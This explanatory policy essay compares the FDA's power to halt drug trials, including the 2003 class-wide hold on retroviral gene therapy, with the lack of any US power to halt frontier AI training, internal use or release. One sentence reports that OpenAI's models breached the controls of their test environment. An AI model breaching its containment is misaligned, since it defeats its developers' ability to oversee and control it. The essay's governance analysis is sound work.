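# Why drug regulators can halt a whole type of treatment and no one can halt frontier AI training

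## What would it mean to halt a type of drug, or a type of AI system?

On 14 January 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended every active American trial of one type of gene therapy, in which researchers use a modified retrovirus to insert a gene into blood stem cells. A second child in a French trial of such a treatment had developed a condition resembling leukaemia. In an announcement reprinted in Third World Network's *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials* (2003), the FDA called the halt precautionary and said it had found no leukaemia from gene therapy in any American study of modified retroviruses.

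No American statute gives any agency a similar power over the training of frontier AI models, the general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current capability. The main reason is that drug developers need legal permission to proceed and AI developers do not. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress passed as *P.L. 75–717* (1938), nobody may introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, and a company that wants to ship an unapproved drug to doctors for testing needs an exemption. The FDA can halt a trial by suspending that exemption. No law bans training a model, so a developer needs no exemption, and an official who wanted to stop the work would have to find a legal ground for doing so. Executive Order 14409, the US government's 2026 order on frontier AI, does not change this. It expressly declines to authorise mandatory preclearance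 and, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out, does not specify who may order a developer to halt a deployment.

### Trials, sponsors and holds

The FDA, which regulates drugs in the United States, decides first whether a new medicine may be tested on people and later whether the manufacturer may sell it. Researchers usually test a drug on people in three phases of clinical trials, each larger than the last. In Phase 1, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research for the public, 20 to 80 people typically take the drug over several months while researchers look for side effects and the dose the body can tolerate. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients for as long as two years. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 for one to four years, which is long enough to show whether the drug works and to catch rarer or slower harms. About 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1 and about 33%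 from Phase 2, so fewer than one in four of the drugs that enter trials reach Phase 3.

The sponsor of a drug trial is whoever initiates it and takes responsibility for it. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the federal regulations on drug trials, allows a drug company, a university, a government agency or an individual to be a sponsor. Before starting the trial, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application (IND), a request for an exemption from the shipping ban, and waits 30 days while the FDA reviews it.

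In a clinical hold, the FDA orders a drug's sponsor to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way. According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, nobody may receive the drug in a proposed trial that is on hold. In an ongoing trial, researchers may not give it to anyone new, and patients already taking it are expected to stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. Holds are rare, and more often the agency sends the sponsor comments and lets the trial go ahead.

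A modality is a type of treatment defined by how it works, regardless of the product or its maker. Gene therapy with retroviral vectors is one example. The definitions that open the trial regulations do not include the term, and the FDA addresses its orders to the sponsors of particular trials. A class-wide hold is therefore a set of clinical holds that the agency places together on all trials that share a modality or a risk. In January 2003, the agency placed such a hold on trials using retroviral vectors in blood stem cells, "without regard to the disease being treated", according to an FDA official's summary in the National Institutes of Health's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (2003).

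### From training run to public release

A frontier model begins with a training run, a computation that can use large numbers of specialised chips (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

To train an AI model, a developer feeds very large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of connected units. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, which engineers call weights. The finished weights are a file that a computer can copy like any other. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP. Many regulatory proposals use it as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of developers small.

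After the initial run, developers train the model further to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or reason through a problem in steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this later training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from size alone. So if a law halted only the large initial run, developers could go on improving the models they already had. Even a ban on all training would let them use more computation for each answer.

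Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the model is later released. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

Developers release models to the public in two ways. Most American developers offer their best models as a service, keeping the weights on computers they control and running the model on requests that users send. They can restrict or end access at any time. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it privately. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the developer can no longer revise the choices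 it made in training, and that modified versions become hard to trace as they spread.

### Four things a pause could stop

People use the word "pause" for measures that would act at quite different points in this sequence.

| What stops | Who has to stop doing what | Nearest counterpart in drug law |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer stops producing a new model or developing an existing one further | None. Laboratory and animal work needs no IND |
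| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and software stop using the model | A loose one: a trial also comes before sale |
| Release | The developer does not give outsiders access | A close one: a hold on a proposed trial, or refusal of approval to sell |
| Continued access | Outsiders stop using a model they already have | A close one for a service: taking patients off a trial drug, or a drug off the market. None for published weights |

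*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) proposes a system that would prevent training runs above an agreed threshold. The US government's interventions in June 2026 concerned access to finished models instead. It acted against an Anthropic model three days after the model's public release, and OpenAI delayed a release at the government's request. Companies' voluntary policies can also cover one kind of halt without the other. Meta's policy has a four-step process for pausing development but does not address withdrawing a model from use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) links this omission to Meta's practice of publishing model weights.

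Only training has no drug counterpart, because the trial regulations cover clinical investigations, which they define as experiments that involve giving a drug to, or using it with, at least one human subject. A drug meant solely for test-tube or animal experiments is exempt if the supplier follows certain shipping rules. According to FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, the agency's role begins when a sponsor has screened a molecule in animals and wants to try it in people. At that point the molecule "changes in legal status", though its chemistry stays the same. The FDA does set quality standards for the animal studies that sponsors submit, but a chemist needs no IND to make a new compound.

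A clinical hold limits patients' exposure to a treatment but lets researchers keep developing it. The 2003 holds barred researchers from giving the treatment to new patients, but anyone could still build better vectors and test them in mice, and the scientists advising the government wanted more of that work. On 10 February 2003, with the holds in force, the NIH committee discussed a draft recommendation that the institutes support research on how to direct an inserted gene to a chosen place in the genome. Ricardo Sorensen, an immunologist at the meeting, suggested that gene transfer was no longer justified for the children's disease until researchers knew more, and he also asked for further laboratory experiments.

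A halt on training would apply earlier, when a system is being made. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a regime in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold and restrict research that would undermine the ban, including research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. People could go on using existing systems. The medical equivalent would be a ban on making new compounds, and on some of the chemistry behind them, while patients went on taking every drug already on the market. The argument for halting training is that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor its use even on small clusters of chips, and it would be far easier never to train it. The exemption for existing systems rests on the paper's judgement that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. If that judgement is wrong, a training ban would come too late to prevent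 the dangerous models that already exist.

A model can also do damage while still in its developer's hands, whereas an experimental drug in a laboratory freezer has no effect on patients. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached the controls of their test environment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, because a company that uses its best model to speed up AI research is shaping its future products. A drug in a Phase 1 trial does not help to design its successor. A government that blocked only the release of a model would leave the developer free to use that model to build the next one.

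A halt on release can still be useful. If the worry is that criminals will use a model to write malicious code, keeping it from the public deals with much of the problem, and such a rule would look much like drug law. A halt on release is less useful against dangers that arise inside the company, where the law also lacks a clear event to regulate. It is usually easy to establish whether a person has received a drug, but current AI rules leave the boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" unclear, and a model that a company uses every day in its own laboratories can fall on either side.

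Gene therapy resembles AI most closely in continued access. A doctor cannot remove an inserted gene the way they can take a patient off a pill. In the French trial, nearly all the T cells, a type of immune cell, in the children's blood carried the vector. The FDA could require sponsors to warn patients who had already had such treatment and to monitor them for leukaemia. Published weights cannot be recalled either, but anyone who has them can copy them for someone else, whereas a patient's altered cells stay in that patient.

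American law is the natural place to make the comparison because the best-known class-wide hold and most frontier developers are American. Other countries can also stop trials. In September 2002, after the first French case and four months before the FDA's broader action, German authorities recommended a hold on all trials using cells modified with retroviruses. The FDA had no authority over the French trial in which both children fell ill, and an American ban on training would similarly not by itself bind DeepSeek in China or Mistral in France.

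## Why does testing a drug on people need permission, and what does permission oblige a sponsor to do?

Testing a new drug on people in the United States needs permission because researchers need a supply of the drug, and section 505(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids anyone to ship it unapproved. The ban applies even if the drug is harmless and the FDA has never heard of it, so the agency does not have to prove danger before it can object. A rule that makes an activity unlawful until an authority permits it or lets a review period pass is a pre-market gate.

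Section 505(a) covers commerce between states, which Congress has constitutional power to regulate, but does not mention manufacture. Some states go further. The Florida statute *New drugs; sale, manufacture, repackaging, distribution* forbids people to make a new drug, hold it for sale or give it away unless federal approval has taken effect or the federal government has otherwise permitted its shipment.

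### An exemption from a ban

On its own, the ban would make new medicines impossible. To get a drug approved, a company must send the FDA full reports of investigations into whether it is safe and effective, along with its composition and how it is made. The U.S. Code requires the evidence of effectiveness to include clinical investigations. The company therefore needs trial results, but the ban stops it from shipping an unapproved drug to the doctors who would run the trial.

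Section 505(i) solves the problem by directing the Secretary of Health and Human Services to exempt drugs intended solely for investigational use by experts with suitable training and experience. The FDA exercises the Secretary's powers under the Act, which include attaching conditions to the exemption to protect public health. The eCFR rules still list "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug" as a synonym for IND, and this older name describes the IND's legal character better than the modern one does.

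While an IND is in effect, the sponsor may ship the drug for the trial and for little else. It may not distribute the drug commercially, test-market it or promote it as safe or effective for the use under study. The package must carry a warning that federal law limits the drug to investigational use. A sponsor that wants to charge patients in a trial must first get the FDA's written authorisation and show that it could not run the trial without charging, and it can recover only the direct costs of supplying the drug. These limits keep sponsors from building a market for an experimental drug before the FDA has judged it. A company whose trial stops can lose years of work, but it should not have many paying customers who depend on the drug.

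The exemption lasts only as long as the sponsor and the doctors running the trial meet its conditions. If the FDA terminates an IND, the sponsor must end every trial under it and recall or otherwise dispose of the unused drug. A sponsor may also withdraw an IND at any time, with much the same consequences. In either case, the original prohibition applies again as soon as the exemption ends, so the FDA does not need to create a new one. A clinical hold is a milder measure that stops a trial but leaves the IND in place.

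The government can stop a drug in trials much more easily than one that pharmacies already sell. The Secretary may prohibit a trial "at any time", and a division director at the FDA ordinarily makes that decision. Once the FDA has approved a drug, the U.S. Code requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing before the Secretary can withdraw the approval. The Secretary can suspend an approval at once on finding an imminent hazard to public health, but may not delegate that power, and the company is entitled to an expedited hearing after the suspension.

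Researchers can run a trial of a drug already on the market without an IND if they do not intend the trial to support a new use or a significant change in labelling or advertising, and if the dose, the patients and the way of giving the drug do not significantly increase the risk. They must still obtain patients' consent and an ethics board's approval. The trial rules do not apply to a doctor who prescribes an approved drug for an unapproved use in ordinary practice. The FDA knows most about who is using a drug, and for what, before it approves the drug.

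### How the exemption became stricter

The 1938 Act gave the FDA control over the sale of new drugs but exempted drugs under investigation. A company could send a new drug to doctors for study without getting the FDA's permission or even telling the agency first. The American company Merrell distributed thalidomide, a sedative, this way while the FDA was still considering whether to let the company sell it. Thalidomide was on sale in other countries, where it caused severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The FDA never approved Merrell's application, but American patients still took the drug.

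Congress responded with amendments that became law on 10 October 1962. They allowed the government to make the exemption depend on what a company did before and during a trial. Section 505(i) now lets the Secretary require a company to report laboratory and animal tests adequate to justify giving the drug to people. The Secretary may also require the company to get each doctor to sign an agreement to supervise the patients personally and not pass the drug on to anyone else, and to keep records and report the trial's data. These requirements are at the Secretary's discretion, but patients' consent is compulsory, with narrow exceptions. After the amendments passed, the FDA wrote regulations that required sponsors to file a notice of the exemption they were claiming.

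The amendments also strengthened enforcement. Before 1962, courts could not issue injunctions under the Act against companies that refused to open required records or admit inspectors. Congress removed both exceptions, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The change was brief but important, because an agency that cannot enter a building or see the files has little chance of knowing whether a company has really stopped.

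The modern rules date largely from March 1987, when the FDA rewrote them. The agency was already stopping trials through clinical holds, and the new regulations set out a procedure for doing so. The statute now also gives the FDA this power, and it keeps any grounds for a hold that the agency had established by regulation before 21 November 1997.

### Why the ban covers gene therapy

Although a retroviral vector is very different from a pill, gene therapy came under this system without a statute of its own because Congress had defined the covered products broadly.

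Section 351 of the Public Health Service Act sets a separate ban for vaccines, blood products and other medicines of biological origin. Under U.S. Code's *Biological Products* (2021), nobody may introduce a biological product into interstate commerce without a biologics licence. As with ordinary drugs, products under investigation must be exempted, on terms set by the Secretary. The definition of a biological product includes viruses, serums, toxins, vaccines, blood and any "analogous product" that could be used to prevent, treat or cure a disease. Although it doesn't mention genes, the definition covers a virus that carries a gene into a patient's cells to treat an inherited disease.

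The same section applies the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to biological products, except that a licensed product does not also need approval as a new drug. The FDA's trial regulations therefore treat a "biological drug" in a trial as an investigational new drug, so the sponsor of a gene therapy trial must file an IND, wait the same 30 days and submit the same reports as the sponsor of a trial of tablets. This was also true at the time of the 2003 holds. The April 2004 edition of the eCFR rules, published little more than a year later, has the same wording on which trials need an IND.

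Congress defined these products broadly, mainly by their purpose of treating disease in people. The FDA therefore did not have to predict how future treatments would work, or wait for new legislation when a new technology reached patients.

### The 30-day wait

An IND must describe the trial's design, the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and the results of earlier tests. The applicant must also certify that the basic safety reports are accurate. The IND takes effect automatically after the FDA's 30-day review unless the agency orders a clinical hold, though the FDA can let the trial begin sooner.

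The FDA's silence therefore counts as permission. This spares sponsors from waiting indefinitely for an answer, but it puts pressure on the agency's reviewers, who have a month to find a reason to object. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, its 1987 explanation of its rules, the FDA acknowledged that the process "gives reviewers little time" and defended quick, informal holds on that ground. The only trials that need express approval are those for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. For these, researchers must file a separate IND and have the FDA's written authorisation before they begin.

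When the FDA reviews an IND for a Phase 1 trial, it concentrates on the safety and rights of the people taking the drug. In later phases it also considers whether the trial is scientifically sound enough to support a decision on approval. The FDA explained in 1987 that it had narrowed its early review to remove obstacles to innovation. It accepted that some poorly designed Phase 1 trials might go ahead as a result, but it expected few of them and thought the safety review would still protect the volunteers.

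The wait applies only to the first submission. Once an IND is in effect, the sponsor can begin another study of the drug as soon as it has sent the FDA the new plan and an ethics board has approved it. The same rule applies to significant changes to a trial already under way, such as a higher dose. If patients face an apparent immediate hazard, the sponsor may make a protective change first and tell the FDA afterwards. After the first month, the agency therefore relies less on the waiting period and more on what sponsors tell it and on its power to intervene at any time.

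### Finding the people and the drug

A regulator that wants to stop an activity has to know who is carrying it out. The standard cover sheet of an IND names the sponsor and the people responsible for monitoring the trial and evaluating safety information. The sponsor or an authorised representative must sign it. If the signatory is based abroad, someone who lives or has a place of business in the United States must sign as well. The FDA can therefore always address an order to someone within reach of American law.

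Sponsors often pay a contract research organisation, a company that runs trials for others, to do much of the work. They can transfer their legal duties to it, but only in writing. Any duty the document does not mention stays with the sponsor. A contractor that fails to meet a duty it has taken on faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would.

The IND also contains a protocol, or written plan, for each study. It names the doctors in charge, called investigators, and gives their qualifications and the hospitals or clinics where they will work. It also states how many patients the researchers expect to enrol, whom they will exclude, the highest dose they plan to give and the tests they will use to watch for harm. A Phase 1 protocol can be a fairly loose outline, except for details critical to safety, but later protocols must be much fuller. The regulator therefore knows where the trial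 is taking place and can check whether the researchers are following the protocol. If they depart from it substantially, the regulator can terminate the IND for that reason alone.

Before the trial begins, the sponsor gives each investigator a brochure that describes the drug, its effects in animals and people, and the risks to expect. The brochure must cover risks suggested by experience with the drug or with related drugs. It is mainly for the investigators, but it also gives the FDA a dated record of what the sponsor knew and had told people. The FDA can use that record to judge whether a later injury was unexpected.

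The sponsor may ship the drug only to investigators in the trial. Each investigator must first sign a statement promising to follow the protocol, conduct or supervise the work personally and report adverse events. Investigators may give the drug only to patients supervised by them or by a colleague who answers to them. The sponsor records the recipient, date, quantity and batch of every shipment. Investigators record how much they received and which patients used it, and return any leftover drug when the trial ends or is halted.

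With these records, the FDA can trace a drug from the sponsor to the patient. If a batch is contaminated or a trial has to end, the sponsor knows whom to call and how much of the drug should come back. When Merrell distributed thalidomide, the law did not require it to tell the FDA which doctors had the drug. This kind of tracking suits products that companies make and ship in countable amounts, unlike a file of model weights.

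Sponsors must document their trials and appoint a qualified monitor to oversee them. If a sponsor finds an investigator breaking the rules or ignoring the plan, it must promptly either bring the investigator into line or stop sending the drug and end that person's part in the trial. A private company therefore does much of the day-to-day policing, at its own expense, for an agency that could not put an official in every clinic.

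### News of harm

The FDA can act on a danger only if it hears about it. eCFR's *IND safety reporting* defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence associated with the use of a drug in people. Investigators must report serious adverse events to the sponsor immediately, whether or not they think the drug caused them. The sponsor then decides whether there is evidence of a causal link. If there is, the event is classed as a "suspected adverse reaction", and the sponsor may have to tell the FDA.

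| What happens | What the sponsor must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An unexpected suspected reaction kills a patient or puts one at immediate risk of death | Notify the FDA | 7 calendar days after first receiving the information |
| A serious and unexpected suspected reaction occurs, a known one becomes more frequent, or other research points to a significant risk | Notify the FDA and all participating investigators | 15 calendar days after determining that the information qualifies |
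| The FDA asks for more data about a report | Supply it | 15 calendar days after the request |
| The sponsor determines that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk | Stop the trials that carry the risk | As soon as possible, and within 5 working days |
| The anniversary of the IND's taking effect | Send an annual report | 60 days |

A single case can be enough to require a report if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as some kinds of liver injury are. A more common event, such as a heart attack in an elderly patient, may have nothing to do with the drug. The sponsor has to report such events only if an analysis of the whole trial shows that they are more frequent among patients who took the drug than in a comparison group. Otherwise the FDA would receive many reports of illnesses that patients would have had anyway.

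Sponsors must also look beyond their own patients and promptly review safety information from any source, including foreign regulators, scientific papers and unpublished work. They must report findings from other people's clinical studies that suggest a significant risk to anyone taking their drug, as well as animal or laboratory results that suggest such a risk, for example that the drug could cause cancer. Each report must identify the sponsor's earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse what the new one means given those. An event also counts as unexpected if the brochure mentions it only as occurring with a class of drugs, and not with this particular drug. Under the current wording, from 2010, an American sponsor with a similar vector would have to consider whether a case of leukaemia in a French trial pointed to a significant risk for its own patients. These provisions help a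 regulator notice when a problem in one trial may be a problem with the modality.

One weakness of the 15-day rule is that the clock starts when the sponsor determines that an event qualifies, which is partly a judgement by a company with money at stake. A sponsor that takes a generous view of its drug can delay the deadline or conclude that no report is due. The seven-day rule for deaths and life-threatening reactions is tighter because its clock starts when the sponsor first receives the information.

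The regulations partly offset the incentive to stay quiet. A safety report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the sponsor can still deny that it did, so a company can warn the FDA early without conceding a lawsuit. A sponsor that conceals harm puts the whole programme at risk, because the FDA may propose to terminate an IND if the sponsor fails to investigate and report serious unexpected events promptly.

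Finally, a sponsor that determines that its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk must discontinue the trials concerned, even without an order from the FDA. It must also notify the agency, the ethics boards and every investigator who has ever taken part, and account for the remaining stock. The FDA could order a halt on the same basic ground of risk.

Annual reports are slower but cover more. Each one gives the status of every study, including how many people were meant to take part, how many did and how many dropped out. The sponsor lists everyone who died during the trial with the cause of death, summarises the year's safety reports and new animal studies, and describes its plans for the coming year. It must also report any country that has suspended or withdrawn the drug from sale. Officials considering a halt can use these reports to see how many patients it would affect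 and what work it would interrupt.

### Access to check

Much of the information in an IND comes from the company that wants to run the trial, so the FDA needs ways to verify it. Sponsors and investigators must let FDA officers see and copy trial records at reasonable times, and a sponsor must also send records to the agency on written request. Investigators keep a case history for every patient, including evidence of consent. They must disclose patients' names only if the FDA needs to study particular cases more closely or has reason to believe that the records do not describe real patients or real results. Sponsors and investigators must keep their records for two years after the drug is approved or, if it never is, for two years after the investigational work ends and the FDA has been notified.

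A sponsor must stop shipping the drug to an investigator who does not keep records or will not produce them. The FDA can disqualify investigators who repeatedly or deliberately break the rules or submit false information. It first gives them a chance to explain and, if it rejects the explanation, a hearing. A disqualified investigator may not receive experimental products or run trials in support of any product the FDA regulates, including medical devices and food additives. The agency also re-examines applications that rely on the investigator's data. Disqualification is a severe sanction for a doctor whose career is in clinical research, and the FDA can impose it without going to court.

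An institutional review board, a panel outside both the company and the FDA, conducts ethics review to protect the people in a trial. The board must approve each study before the study begins and keep reviewing it afterwards. Investigators report unanticipated problems to the board and may not change the research without its consent, except to remove an immediate hazard. The board may catch a problem that the FDA misses in its 30-day review, and it can refuse to let the trial proceed.

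This access requires sponsors to give up some secrecy, which could make them reluctant to cooperate. Congress dealt with that concern in the U.S. Code's list of prohibited acts. People who obtain trade secrets through the FDA's powers may not use them for their own advantage or reveal them outside the department, except to a court in a case under the Act. The same provision preserves Congress's right to see information within a committee's jurisdiction.

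A sponsor can ask the FDA to waive a requirement, by telephone in an emergency. The agency may agree if the waiver would not expose patients to a significant and unreasonable risk. The sponsor must also show a good reason, for instance that the requirement is unnecessary in its case or that it can achieve the same purpose another way.

### What happens to those who ignore the rules

Section 301 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits, among other acts, shipping a new drug in breach of section 505, failing to keep the records or make the reports required for investigational drugs, and refusing to let an inspector in. Both the person who commits such an act and anyone who causes it are liable. A sponsor that kept shipping a drug after the FDA had terminated its IND would commit the same basic offence as a company that had never applied.

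The government's main ways to respond all involve the courts. A federal district court can order the company to stop. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, which carry up to one year in prison and a $1,000 fine, and they don't have to prove intent for the basic offence. The maximum rises to three years and $10,000 for a repeat offence or one committed with intent to defraud or mislead. A note in the U.S. Code refers readers to the general federal law on fines, which allows much larger sums. McLean, a federal judge, recorded an early case in which prosecutors brought charges in October 1965 over a new drug that the defendants had allegedly shipped without an approved application on 14 November 1962, five weeks after the thalidomide amendments became law.

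The government can also seize the drug itself by filing a case against it in any district where it is found. If the court condemns the drug because section 505 forbids its shipment, the drug must be destroyed. The owner of mislabelled goods can sometimes recover them by correcting the label, but the owner of an unapproved drug cannot, because a new label would not make it approved. Inspectors who have reason to believe a drug is adulterated or misbranded can order the company to keep it where it is for up to 20 days, or 30 if the government needs longer to bring a case.

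Companies do not always comply when the FDA tells them they are breaking the law, and court action takes time. In early 1976, according to a decision published by Justia, the agency notified Rucker Pharmacal that three prescription drugs it had sold for several years were new drugs without approval. The company denied that they were new and refused to stop selling them. The government began a seizure action on 20 September. Under a default ban, argument tends to move to whether the ban applies. Rucker did not need to defend the drugs as safe if it could persuade a court that they were not "new drugs".

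Courts do not have to wait for the FDA to settle that question through its own procedures. In *United States v. Mosinee Research Corporation*, a federal appeals court noted that the Supreme Court had described injunctions, criminal penalties and seizure as "a second line of defense". The appeals court thought it inconceivable that Congress meant a court to stand by during lengthy administrative proceedings when the government sought a preliminary injunction to protect public health.

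Even without these penalties, most sponsors would have little to gain from running a trial in defiance of the FDA, because they hope to sell the drug and need the agency to accept their trial data and approve their application. The penalties matter more for someone who isn't seeking approval, such as a clinic selling an unapproved treatment directly to patients. The clinic has probably filed no IND, which leaves the FDA without a protocol, shipping records or a named person to contact. Officials first have to find out that the treatment exists, and then prove in court that the clinic is breaking the law.

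## How does the FDA stop a trial, and who can overrule it?

Once a sponsor has filed an investigational new drug application, the FDA can stop its trial with a telephone call. A division director usually makes the decision and doesn't need a hearing or a court order. More senior officials or a judge can reverse the decision later, but the trial normally stays stopped in the meantime.

Congress wrote the FDA's power to stop a trial into the statute in 1997. Section 505(i)(3), as printed in the U.S. Code (2020), lets the Secretary prohibit a trial if the Secretary determines that the drug represents "an unreasonable risk to the safety" of the people in it. The Secretary must consider the investigators' qualifications, the information about the drug, the trial's design, the disease and the patients' health. A risk acceptable for people dying of cancer may therefore be unreasonable for healthy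 volunteers. The Secretary may also stop a trial for any other reason the FDA has established by regulation.

### Grounds for a hold

The regulations set out different grounds for different kinds of trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), the FDA may hold a Phase 1 trial if it finds any of these problems:

- The trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
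- The investigators lack the training and experience to run it.
- The investigator's brochure is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The IND does not contain enough information to assess the risks.
- The trial is for a life-threatening disease and excludes men or women who could have children, because the drug might harm their fertility or a future child. There are exceptions, for instance for a disease that affects only one sex.

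The same grounds apply in Phases 2 and 3, and the FDA may also stop a trial whose plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Design matters more at these stages because a poorly designed trial can expose hundreds of people to a drug without showing whether it works.

The problem is often specific. The FDA gives the example of a trial that would dose everyone at the same time with a drug likely to cause sudden, unpredictable reactions. If the researchers staggered the doses, they could stop after the first bad reaction. A drug might also contain impurities that could harm people, or be too unstable to last through the trial.

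The FDA has wider powers over trials that are not "adequate and well-controlled", the standard for reliable evidence that a drug works. It can stop such a trial even if the participants are in no danger. It can do so if the trial is drawing patients away from a better-designed one, if it would use up scarce supplies of the drug, or if the Commissioner, who heads the agency, determines that it would not be in the public interest.

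Of the grounds for stopping a trial, missing information favours the FDA most. The agency can stop a trial when the sponsor has not supplied enough evidence to judge a drug's danger, so it doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous. Uncertainty therefore counts against the sponsor, which is asking for an exemption from a ban. An official who wanted to stop an AI training run could not use this ground, because developers don't have to submit an application.

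### How a hold begins and ends

The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research reviews most medicines, while its Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research reviews products such as vaccines and gene therapies. *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the drug centre's internal manual, describes how officials decide whether to impose a hold. Specialist reviewers recommend a hold and record their reasons. Their team leaders sign the review and note whether they agree. The division director then decides, and may not delegate the decision to anyone more junior.

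The FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. At the drug centre, a manager of at least team-leader rank must take part in the discussion. At the biologics centre, officials who try and fail to reach the sponsor may place the hold without discussion.

The official may give the order by telephone, email or letter. It can be brief, but it identifies the trials it covers and the basis for stopping them. Recruitment then ends, and patients already taking the drug normally come off it. The division director must send a written explanation within 30 days. The statute requires the FDA to specify the information it based the hold on, which the sponsor can then answer and a court can review. Under the drug centre's policy, the letter also sets out what the sponsor must do to address the problem.

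To restart the trial, the sponsor sends a "complete response" that addresses every deficiency listed in the hold letter. The drug centre aims to decide within 14 days whether the response is complete. The FDA must answer in writing, with reasons, within 30 days, but this deadline starts only when it receives a complete response. It may lift the hold, keep it, or let some of the work resume. A response that covers every point may still fail to satisfy the reviewers, who can also raise new problems they find in it.

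The FDA's silence counts as permission after a first filing, but a sponsor may not restart a halted trial until the FDA tells it to proceed, even if the agency misses its deadline. Delay therefore hurts the sponsor more than the agency. In an agreement on the fees that drug companies pay towards reviews, the FDA committed to answering 90% of complete responses on time, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Guthrie (2023).

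### Partial holds and termination

The FDA can impose a full hold, which stops all the trials under an IND, or a partial hold, which stops some of them, or part of one, and lets the rest continue. For example, it might allow a three-month trial but forbid extending it to a year.

Termination ends the IND itself. The ordinary procedure, described in eCFR's *Termination*, protects the sponsor more than a hold does, but the FDA can terminate an IND without the preliminary steps if it concludes there is an immediate and substantial danger to health.

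| Measure | What stops | Who decides | When the sponsor can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial hold | Some trials, or part of one | Usually the division director | In discussions beforehand, unless the danger is immediate, and in writing afterwards |
| Full hold | All trials under the IND | Usually the division director | As for a partial hold |
| Ordinary termination | The IND and all its trials | The FDA, after a written proposal | Within 30 days of the proposal, and then at a hearing if the FDA rejects the explanation |
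| Immediate termination | The IND and all its trials | The director of the drug or biologics centre | At a hearing afterwards, on whether to reinstate the IND |

The grounds for termination overlap with those for a hold but also cover misconduct, such as false statements in the IND or commercial promotion of the drug. In Phases 2 and 3, the FDA may also propose termination if there is convincing evidence that the drug does not work. The FDA generally tries informal discussion or a hold first.

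A long hold can also lead to termination. If all the trials under an IND stay on hold for a year, the FDA may make the IND inactive, and after five years of inactivity the agency may propose to terminate it. A sponsor that never supplies the missing evidence can therefore lose its IND even if the FDA never finds that the drug is dangerous.

### How often holds happen and how long they last

In fiscal 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new INDs and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year. Problems with chemistry or manufacturing were the most common reason for a hold, ahead of clinical problems and animal toxicology. The count includes only holds that prevented a trial from starting, not holds on trials already under way.

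Later totals are higher. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) counted 380 holds at the drug centre in fiscal 2022 (259 full and 121 partial). The total for 2018 was 234. Part of the increase may reflect more research. The letter that Guthrie and Anna Eshoo, another member of Congress, sent to the biologics centre in March 2023 cited press reports that requests to run trials rose by 43% between 2014 and 2021 while holds rose by 66%. On those figures, holds per request rose by about a sixth.

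The published totals do not match. The letter gives an average of 664 holds a year across the FDA from 2017 to 2021, but Pink Sheet's figures for the two centres add up to only 495 for 2022. The letter also attributes 90% of all holds to the biologics centre, which is hard to reconcile with Pink Sheet's count of 115 holds there in 2022, less than a quarter of the combined total.

The biologics centre gave better evidence on gene therapy in response to a freedom of information request from Pink Sheet, reporting 147 holds on cell and gene therapies in 2018 and 70 in 2022. The share of the centre's INDs put on hold also fell, from 26% in fiscal 2021 to 13% in 2023 and 8.4% by the third quarter of 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). Christopher Joneckis, an official at the centre, credited earlier meetings with sponsors, new procedures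 for imposing holds and better staff training. If he is right, many of the earlier holds were avoidable.

Most holds on gene therapies end within months. Of 33 holds on cell and gene therapies that companies disclosed between 2020 and 2022, the FDA had lifted about 80% by the time researchers stopped tracking them. The lifted holds lasted 6.2 months on average, which probably understates the usual length because it excludes holds still in force. Pink Sheet reports that the FDA lifted a hold on Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy after two months in 2018 and approved the treatment five years later. Bluebird bio waited a year for the agency to lift a partial hold on its treatment for sickle cell disease.

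Publicly known holds are an unrepresentative sample. CGTLive (2024) describes a student's analysis of 94 holds between January 2020 and January 2024, about half of which concerned clinical data. The drug centre alone imposed four times that many in fiscal 2022. Companies usually decide whether to disclose a hold, and an injury to a patient is harder to conceal than a manufacturing problem. The 2013 count may also differ because it covered only new INDs, many of them for drugs that nobody had yet taken.

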